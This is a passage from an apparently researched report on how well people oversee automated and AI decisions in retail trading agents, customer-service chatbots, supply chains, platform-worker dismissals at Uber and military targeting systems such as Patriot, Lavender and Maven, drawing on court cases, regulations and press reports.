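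Traders have an obvious reason to hope so, and the surveys rely on what firms say about themselves, but the evidence is consistent. Among asset managers, who choose investments for clients, Morningstar found generative AI concentrated in fewer than 20 firms, where it sped up work without making the decisions (Investment Week, *AI adoption concentrated and acting as ‘accelerator’ not ‘decision-maker’ in asset management*, 2026). A lack of money does not seem to be the obstacle, since asset managers and private equity firms expected to spend an average of $103 million each on AI over the following year, even as their adoption of agents slowed (Randall, *AI spending in asset management tops $100m as agent adoption stalls*, 2026).

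Conventional algorithms still send orders without human approval, even though AI's autonomy is limited. Older kinds of AI, such as decision trees, already help to tune these algorithms. The reports show only that professional firms have mostly left the choice of strategy to people.

### Agents for small investors

Brokers have moved faster with products for the general public. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists four launches in about three months. Public began offering agents on 31 March, followed by Robinhood on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi later in June. Robinhood lets customers connect an outside AI agent to their accounts but states that it does not control, supervise or audit these agents. Customers accept all the risk of the agents' trades.

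At a trading firm, risk managers set the limits and engineers can build them into the system. A small investor with an agent may have to do both, probably with less knowledge and while holding another job. In the experiment by Yan described earlier, people who wrote a policy for an agent in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action. The market access rule still applies to any broker that sends the agent's orders to an exchange, but its credit limits and error checks would not detect that an agent had put a customer's retirement savings into an unsuitable investment.

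On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about these products and asked for a reply by 31 July. They wanted to know when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether brokers could avoid their usual duties to customers by calling agents third-party tools. They also raised the risk that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades. Even a customer who carefully checked every trade could not notice this, because each customer sees only one account.

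## Who checks the answers and refunds that customer service AI gives?

Customer service depends on customers to notice mistakes, more than software engineering or trading does. In a common arrangement, an AI agent handles some cases alone and passes others to a person. Staff or another AI system later check a sample of the cases the agent handled alone. The clerks who take over difficult cases never see those cases, so they are not reviewing the agent's work.

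### Where a person could step in

Suppose the customer with the broken $400 coffee machine writes to the shop on a Monday evening. The AI agent misreads the delivery date, concludes that the complaint came too late and refuses the refund. The manager lets the agent settle any claim under $500, so nobody has to approve the refusal. People could still correct the mistake at five points.

| When | Who could step in | What must happen first |
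|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | The manager who sets the agent's limits | The manager must foresee this kind of mistake |
| During the conversation | A clerk who takes over | The agent must doubt its answer, or the customer must ask for a person |
| In the next few days | A reviewer who reads a sample of conversations | The sample must include this one |
| After a complaint | A clerk who reopens the case | The customer must suspect a mistake and persist |
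| Months later | An ombudsman or a court | The customer must think $400 is worth the trouble |

An agent that misreads a date is unlikely to flag its answer as doubtful, so the shop's best chance of finding the mistake without the customer's help is to review a random sample of conversations. Suppose the agent again gets 58 of its 2,880 daily decisions wrong. Reviewers who read 2% of conversations would see about one of those 58. Within a month they could estimate the error rate well enough for the manager to tighten the agent's limits. That is useful oversight of the agent, but it wouldn't help the other 57 customers. Another AI system could read every conversation, though it might misread the same date.

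### How much of the work AI does

Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*, reports that AI agents resolve 80% to 90% of support interactions at the most advanced customers of Zendesk, a customer service software company. At Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, an AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer inquiries in 2025, a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive (2025). Both companies have reason to advertise high figures, and Zendesk's figure covers only its most advanced customers, so the typical share is probably lower.

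These figures also depend on what counts as resolved. Zendesk charges for an automated resolution only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation confirms that the agent dealt with the customer's problem. This should exclude customers who write back to complain the next day, but it might not exclude the owner of the coffee machine, who may believe the refusal and give up. Unless the evaluating system checks the delivery date independently, the refusal will look like a polite and correct explanation of the shop's rules.

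Zendesk earns up to $2 when its own evaluation finds that the AI resolved a case, and nothing when the case goes to a person. The shop can object to a bill, but it has little reason to object to a refusal that saved it $400. Under a new plan for some customers, Zendesk charges from 99 cents for each resolved conversation, whether AI or a person resolved it. Zendesk then loses nothing by involving a person, but the shop still pays that person's wages.

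Employment has fallen much less than these shares might suggest. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts the number of call center workers worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year fall. The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it.

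Contact centers and related outsourcing firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). South Africa's outsourcing industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year, according to industry body figures in Mzekandaba's *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (2026). Employment could still be falling globally, because companies can move work to cheaper countries while employing fewer people overall. The Philippine total also includes workers who don't answer customers, and The Straits Times notes that hiring might have been even stronger without AI.

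The growth is good evidence that AI has not yet replaced most service workers. It is weak evidence about oversight, because a clerk hired to answer calls does not check the AI agent's answers to other people. There may also be more answers to check. Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, told Tutova that he had contacted companies about ten times in one week, more than in the past year, because AI now makes service instant. If other customers do the same, then even at a company that keeps all its staff, people will see a smaller share of the conversations.

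### A customer who found the mistake

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that said the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

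Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but Air Canada still didn't pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that claim and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

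Air Canada apparently learnt of its chatbot's wrong answer from Moffatt, a customer, although anyone who had compared the answer with the page it linked to would have seen the contradiction. An employee then agreed that the chatbot was wrong, but either lacked the authority to pay Moffatt or chose not to.

The chatbot promised money, so Moffatt asked for it and discovered the mistake when the airline refused. If the chatbot had wrongly said that no reduction existed, Moffatt would probably have paid the full fare and never known. Public complaints therefore expose some of this sector's errors unusually well but underrepresent wrong refusals that sound plausible. The tribunal decided only Moffatt's claim, so the case doesn't show how many other travellers received the same answer.

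### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna introduced its AI assistant in early 2024 and let it manage refunds and returns, among other tasks. OpenAI, whose models power the assistant, reports in its promotional account *Klarna* that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as human agents and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year.

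In May 2025, in remarks reproduced in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cutting costs and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna then promised customers they could always reach a person, and began recruiting people to answer them from home.

This was a smaller change than the headlines suggested. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that Klarna began by recruiting two people. It hoped the new workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it already paid outside firms to provide. Meanwhile the assistant's workload kept growing, and Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of 853 agents by the third quarter of 2025.

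Klarna has not gone back to its old staffing since then. It spent $51 million on customer service and operations in the last quarter of 2025, up 10% from a year earlier, while the value of purchases made through Klarna grew 32%, according to its *Form 6-K* (2026). Klarna's *Interim report* (2026) gives an average of 2,588 full-time equivalent employees for the first half of 2026, a fifth fewer than a year earlier. That figure covers every department, so it doesn't show how many people answer customers.

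Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* says that customers can use the AI assistant at any hour and ask for a person or a callback if it can't solve their problem. Klarna also surveys customers about whether their problem was resolved, looks for common causes of complaints and reports the trends to senior managers every month. These are reasonable ways to supervise the assistant as a whole, provided customers can tell when it has given them a wrong answer.

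Klarna is therefore evidence that a company can restore access to people after cutting too far. It is weaker evidence that a company can restore human checks on AI's decisions, because Klarna never announced that people would do more checking. The outside agents also made the change easier, since a company that had dismissed everyone who knew how to settle a disputed payment would have had to train replacements first. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had lost some of this knowledge when it laid off experienced staff.

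### Rights to reach a person

In Zendesk's own survey, 84% of consumers wanted to be able to reach a person. Some laws now require this. From 19 June 2026, a European Union directive on financial services sold at a distance lets consumers insist on speaking to a person when a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a contract. They can do so before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. From November 2026, the EU's revised consumer credit rules let people ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to judge whether they can afford a loan.

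Spain's customer service law of December 2025 applies beyond finance, to large companies in general and to suppliers of basic services such as electricity. It forbids them to make an automated system the only way for customers to contact them, and it gave them a year to adapt.

The Keep Call Centers in America bill, now before the US Congress, is mainly meant to discourage companies from moving jobs abroad. It would also require them to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

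A right to reach a person helps customers who already suspect a mistake. Someone who believes the AI's refusal won't ask for a clerk, so the refusal stands. In Baum and Laux's terms, the clerk is a switch that only the customer can press. The right may also achieve little if the clerk can only repeat the AI's answer. Moffatt reached people at Air Canada and still had to go to a tribunal. A stronger rule would require that the clerk have authority to change the outcome and that companies check some refusals nobody disputes.

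### Do low stakes make this a poor warning?

Because most mistakes in customer service are easy to reverse, companies can stop reviewing individual answers early without being reckless. Their oversight of customer service AI may therefore reveal nothing about oversight in sectors where mistakes are more serious. For example, an airline that lets a chatbot answer questions about fares still puts two pilots in the cockpit.

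This objection is right about the decision to stop checking. If a company stops reading $400 refund refusals because reading them costs too much, we can't infer that it would do the same if a mistake could kill someone. But organisations in sectors where mistakes do more harm may also find it hard to notice that they are supervising too little. Klarna's report for the first quarter of 2025 found no drop in customer satisfaction since the assistant's introduction, yet that May its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, complained of lower quality. He may have meant the outsourced human service as well as the AI, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. Still, a hospital or public agency that relied on similar averages could also miss a decline, and its patients or claimants would find it harder to go elsewhere.

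The stakes in customer service can also be high. Klarna trains employees to recognise customers who are vulnerable because of illness, bereavement or money trouble, and lets them write off a debt where the circumstances justify it. A customer who mentions a partner's death only to the AI assistant depends on it to recognise that they may be vulnerable and bring in an employee who can write off the debt. If the assistant offers a standard repayment plan instead, the conversation may still end politely and look like a success.

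Customers may also become less reliable at finding mistakes. Eggemeier thinks that most interactions next year could be between companies' AI agents and customers' own AI assistants. The coffee machine's owner might then learn only that the shop had refused, without seeing the wrong delivery date in its explanation. But an assistant could also check every refusal against the receipt and appeal with almost no effort, which would reveal more of the shop's mistakes than customers do now. The shop would then receive many more appeals and have to decide whether people or another AI agent should answer them.

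## Can warehouse, delivery and supply-chain staff still overrule the software?

Software probably helps decide how many coffee machines a shop keeps in stock, which route the delivery van takes and which driver gets the job. Some of these decisions concern goods and others concern workers. Planners change stock orders as an ordinary part of their job, and often learn within days whether the change helped. But if the software closes a driver's account, the driver has to persuade somebody at the company to review the decision, and may have no income in the meantime.

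### Changing a stock order

At set intervals, many automatic ordering systems add up the stock on the shelf and on order and compare the total with a minimum, which they recalculate as their sales forecast changes. If the total is below the minimum, the software proposes enough whole cases to reach it. Suppose a shop's minimum for one model of coffee machine is 40, it has 23 on the shelf or on order, and a case holds six. The software proposes three cases, because two would bring the total to only 35.

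A planner can accept the three cases or change the number. If the order goes to the supplier at 6 p.m. unless the planner changes it, the planner is a human on the loop. The planner may change it because of information the software lacks, such as that a competitor down the road is closing, or just because they dislike seeing a half-empty shelf.

Store managers at one supermarket chain regularly changed the orders their software proposed, as van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007) found in *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*. They analysed orders, deliveries and till records for 19,417 combinations of product and store across five stores. Managers tended to bring orders forward from busy days to quieter ones, taking account of the work of unpacking goods, which the software ignored. The analysis suggests that the managers improved on the software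 both by spreading out this work and by keeping shelves full enough to sell more.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants at a car spare-parts retailer reduced profitability by about 6% when they overruled a data-driven tool. Their overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing but lost money on older ones. This makes sense if the tool learns from past sales, since a new product has little sales history and a merchant may know why customers want it.

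Overrides have mixed effects in pricing too. Algorithms price the vast majority of products at Zalando, a European online retailer, and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there and found that some overrides improved the company's results while others harmed them. They could also predict to some extent which overrides would do harm, so the company could block those and keep the rest.

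### What fewer overrides might mean

These results make a falling override rate hard to interpret. Suppose the shop's planner changes 100 of 1,000 proposed orders a month. Sixty changes cost $20 each and 40 save $50 each, for a net gain of $800. The planner then cuts back to 40 changes, so the override rate falls from 10% to 4%. The net gain rises to $2,000 if the planner has learnt to leave out the harmful changes, but falls to $320 if the planner is just busier and makes fewer changes of both kinds in the same proportion.

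Staff may also override the software less because it has learnt from their earlier changes. Van Donselaar and colleagues built a method that learnt from managers' changes to proposed orders and then made similar adjustments automatically. It spread the unpacking work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. A chain that adopted it would reasonably expect managers to change fewer orders. But if the chain later moved its deliveries from evenings to mornings, the method would need new examples of managers' changes, and managers who had stopped adjusting orders would not be producing any.

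Average profits can also hide rare, expensive mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes two failures of software that set prices by tracking competitors. One put a textbook on sale for $23 million, and the other priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw either price would have known it was wrong, but preset minimum and maximum prices would also have blocked both. People probably add more when the software's proposals are wrong but look reasonable, which are also the ones a hurried planner is most likely to accept.

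The tools in these studies recommended an order or set a price. An AI agent with wider powers might forecast demand, choose a supplier, negotiate and book the transport. A planner can change an order from three cases to five in a few seconds, but might have to undo several commitments to change one part of an agent's plan. The field studies show that planners can improve a narrow decision, but not whether they will have time to do the same for an agent's whole plan.

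### When software manages people

A bad order for coffee machines only costs the business money, but a warning or dismissal can also be unfair to a worker, even if it makes the warehouse more productive on average.

The scanners that warehouse workers use to track goods also show how fast each person works. In a letter about a Baltimore warehouse, published by The Verge in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon said the company's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers there for low productivity in about a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system.

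A supervisor can judge whether to cancel a warning only by finding out what the scanner did not record. If a worker stops for twelve minutes to help an injured colleague, the log shows the same gap in scans as it would if the worker had been looking at a phone. A supervisor who was there can cancel the warning, but one who manages 80 people from a screen would have to ask, and might have dozens of other warnings to go through that day.

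Software can also treat different reasons for missing work alike because nobody programmed it to distinguish them. In 2020 a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work, even through illness or a strike, by reducing their access to shifts (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). This is a failure of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, since the system did not respond to a reason that should have mattered.

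The software can influence workers without making a decision that anyone could overrule. Researchers at Human Rights Watch, where Simet and Bacciarelli work, spoke to platform drivers in a dozen countries. Drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A manager who carefully reviewed every dismissal would never hear about these rides, because the drivers accepted them.

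### Two reviewers at Uber

Courts have examined human review of dismissals most closely in a dispute between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so the companies had reason to argue that humans were involved.

In one of three linked cases, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Software first used dozens of rules to search for signs of fraud. A risk team then had to consider other facts that might confirm the suspicion or rule it out, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to the summary of the first ruling in WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

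Either employee can block a dismissal, which is strong protection if they investigate independently. If each recognises half of all false accusations, only a quarter will get past both. But if both just read the same alert from the software, the same cases will tend to mislead them, and close to half will get through.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the barrister Turner, 2023) and overturned the lower court's decision on this point. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the drivers or given them a chance to respond, so it treated their dismissals as fully automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

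In an interview, a driver can explain that a detour that looked suspicious avoided a closed road, which the reviewer might not learn from the software. An interview doesn't guarantee a fair decision, though, since the interviewer may have already made up their mind. The court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' work made a difference, which doesn't mean it never did. The court did not establish how many false accusations they caught.

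The court also largely granted drivers' requests to know how Uber and Ola matched them with passengers, calculated fares and scored the risk of fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the companies had to disclose which factors their systems considered and how heavily each counted in general. They could not withhold everything to protect trade secrets. That October a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

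However, the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software may be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. A driver dismissed after a hurried human review could have less right to an explanation than one dismissed by software alone, even if both lost their work because of the same mistake. The rule gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, and courts would then have the difficult job of judging whether the reviewer influences the decision.

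### How long it took to find out

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and when it deactivated them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings.

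Uber plans to appeal and says it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That figure doesn't count suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber told the Associated Press that it dropped the policies years ago and that people now review such decisions, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

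The drivers noticed immediately that they had lost access to work, but establishing how Uber had made the decisions took much longer. More than 170 drivers backed the 2020 French complaint, and the fine came six years later. Platform work therefore reveals harm to individuals well before it reveals a lack of oversight, unless a company publishes its records or a court orders it to.

Human review after a decision can still correct mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Companies later cleared nearly half of those workers, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed. The figures are self-reported and may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that a proper review beforehand would have prevented many deactivations.

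### What the Platform Work Directive changes

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to regulate companies that organise work through apps and websites. It treats workers as employees if the company controls their work, unless the company proves that they are not employees. Its rules on software also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

Under the directive, only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can demand an explanation of significant decisions and ask a person to review them, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that monitor or make decisions about them, and may not process data about their emotional or psychological state.

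The Uber ruling shows why requiring a person to decide is not enough, since two employees had formally decided in that case too. The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not punish these people for overriding the software, which removes one reason to approve whatever it proposes. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions, with workers' representatives involved. These duties cover most of what an overseer needs, but the directive does not require platforms to test how many wrongful dismissals their reviewers catch.

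Most member states have yet to put these rules into effect. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote them into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have implemented parts of the directive. The main provisions of a Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

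Until national laws exist, most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers can't rely on the new rights against a private company, though data protection law still applies. The directive doesn't cover conventional employers, so a company that uses software to direct its own warehouse employees doesn't have to follow it.

Requiring a person to decide would be much harder for the smaller, routine decisions about drivers' work. In a Dutch collective action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants argue that Uber unlawfully sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human intervention. Passengers would not wait for a clerk to compare drivers before each trip. People could more realistically supervise these decisions by setting limits, such as a minimum payment per kilometre, and checking each month whether some drivers consistently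 get worse trips.

### How much can people undo?

A dispatcher can send a van around a flooded road within minutes, and a planner can usually cancel an order before the supplier starts work on it. After that, how hard a decision is to change depends on what other people have already done because of it. If the van arrives at a factory two hours late with a part the production line needs, a better route for the next trip won't recover the lost production.

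An ordering mistake can also grow as it passes from one firm to the next. Suppose the shop's software mistakes a single large office order for a lasting rise in demand and orders 500 coffee machines instead of 50. The manufacturer receives ten times the usual order and buys parts for 600 machines in case demand keeps rising, and its supplier adds a weekend shift. Each firm has responded sensibly to its customer. If the shop's planner discovers the mistake a week later, cancelling the order will save the shop money but leave the manufacturer and its supplier with parts and wages to pay for.

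No central body can pause a supply chain the way a stock exchange can pause trading or cancel absurd trades for everyone at once, so each firm has to catch unusual orders itself. A planner at the manufacturer might call the shop to ask whether it really wants 500 machines. If AI agents handle the order at both firms, nobody will make that call unless someone has set a limit above which a person must check.

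The harm from dismissing a driver is harder to undo. Suppose a company suspends a driver who normally earns €120 a day, finds no fraud, and restores the account after ten days. Restoring the account is easy, but unless the company also pays the lost earnings, the driver is €1,200 worse off. The driver may also have already missed the rent or given up a leased car. The directive requires platforms to correct decisions that infringe workers' rights or, where they can't, to offer adequate compensation.

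## How much do people decide when armed forces use AI to choose targets?

Some weapons find and attack targets on their own after a person launches them. Armed forces also use software that searches intelligence for possible targets and leaves people to decide which to attack. Public debate has focused on the autonomous weapons, but an officer who spends a few seconds approving each recommended target may exercise no more judgment than a soldier who launches a drone that finds its own targets.

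### Where a person decides

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself after someone activates it. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, so a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

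| Arrangement | What a person decides | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends targets | Whether to attack each one | Seconds to days, depending on urgency and how many are waiting |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Which target or group it attacks | Usually until launch |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Whether to stop an attack | Often seconds |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | When and where to release it, and against what kind of target | Until launch, and none afterwards |

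Autonomous weapons are not new. Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that it already fitted the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Whoever launches such a drone decides where it searches, but not which radar it hits. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns more generally that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike.

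One weapon can fit several rows of the table. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can complete a mission alone, as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. An army could drop that approval by changing its procedures, and someone watching the drone fly would see no difference.

A person's decision to attack can also become outdated before the weapons arrive. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The commander approved an attack on a formation in the open, and might have decided differently about a single tank parked beside a clinic.

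### What US policy requires

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles needs a faster procedure than planners choosing a building to bomb next week. But the phrase remains ambiguous, as Human Rights Watch objected in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), so nobody could show from the text alone that a 20-second check is too short.

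Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further input from its operator, and permits such weapons if three senior officials approve each one before formal development and again before use. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or request more input. People would therefore supervise these weapons mainly by limiting what they can do. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive weapons that choose their own targets.

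Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Software that recommends targets receives even less scrutiny. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out targets for an operator to choose from. It therefore reserves its strictest review for cases where a machine formally makes the choice. Software that only recommends targets avoids that review even if the officer using it accepts nearly every recommendation with little checking. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that runs the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target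 to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

The policy has been under revision throughout 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo appears to drop the requirement for human judgment in order to speed up adoption. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Michael Horowitz, who formerly ran the Pentagon office that handles these reviews, thought the memorandum mostly continued existing policy, but that its effect would depend on what the update contained (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Congress may decide the matter itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons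 Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase about human judgment into its draft of the annual defense bill.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of human judgment in automated targeting happened more than twenty years ago. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Soon after, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto the F-16, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

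The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The battery's crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

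The crew had authority and a working control, but lacked the information and training an overseer needs. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they knew little beyond what their own battery told them. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. They also had good reason not to wait, since a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them. The board found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

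A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's wider record in a 2005 report. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

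Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is a low error rate, roughly one in 20,000. But real targets were so rare that two of these 11 engagements were mistakes. A crew that accepted the software's classification would rarely fire on a friendly aircraft, yet a large share of its engagements would be mistakes. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

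### Twenty seconds for each target

A Patriot crew has to decide quickly because something may be flying towards it. Officers choosing bombing targets usually have more time, unless they have too many targets to review. Journalist Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, describes how Israel's army allegedly used an AI system of that name in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

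One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Hamas's armed wing has no women, so a woman's name or voice meant a mistake. But officers could not tell from a target's sex whether Lavender had picked the wrong man, such as one who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone. According to the officers, the army began relying on Lavender's lists after a check of a random sample found them about 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants, and checking their sex would have exposed very few of these errors.

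At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Not everyone on the list became the target of a strike, so the calculation only illustrates how little attention that pace allows.

The army rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and army directives.

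These accounts conflict over what Lavender does. They conflict less over the review, because the army described what analysts are required to do, while the officers described what happened in practice. An army can require independent verification and still give its analysts only 20 seconds for it. The officers' account carries some weight because they agree with one another, but outsiders have no records to check either account against.

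### How fast the software works

Better-sourced figures also suggest that software has greatly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested a system called Maven, which analyses images and other data to help find targets. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that about 20 people using the software could match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), a targeting officer estimated that they could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without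 it.

The average time for each target thus falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Officers could still have more time to decide if, for example, they used to spend 90 seconds finding the right images and 30 deciding, and the software now finds the images instantly. But the officer described the work to Bloomberg as accepting one recommendation after another, which sounds more like the approvals people give coding agents. Bloomberg also reported that the corps's own people identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. At those rates, anyone who simply accepted Maven's answers would have made the unit less accurate, though the software has probably improved since then.

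Armed forces have continued to expand their use of AI to choose targets. Just Security cites the 2026 war in Iran as evidence that AI now automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, points to reports linking American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians. Such a link does not show whether the software chose badly, a person overlooked an error, or someone knowingly accepted the risk to civilians.

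### Does knowing about AI help?

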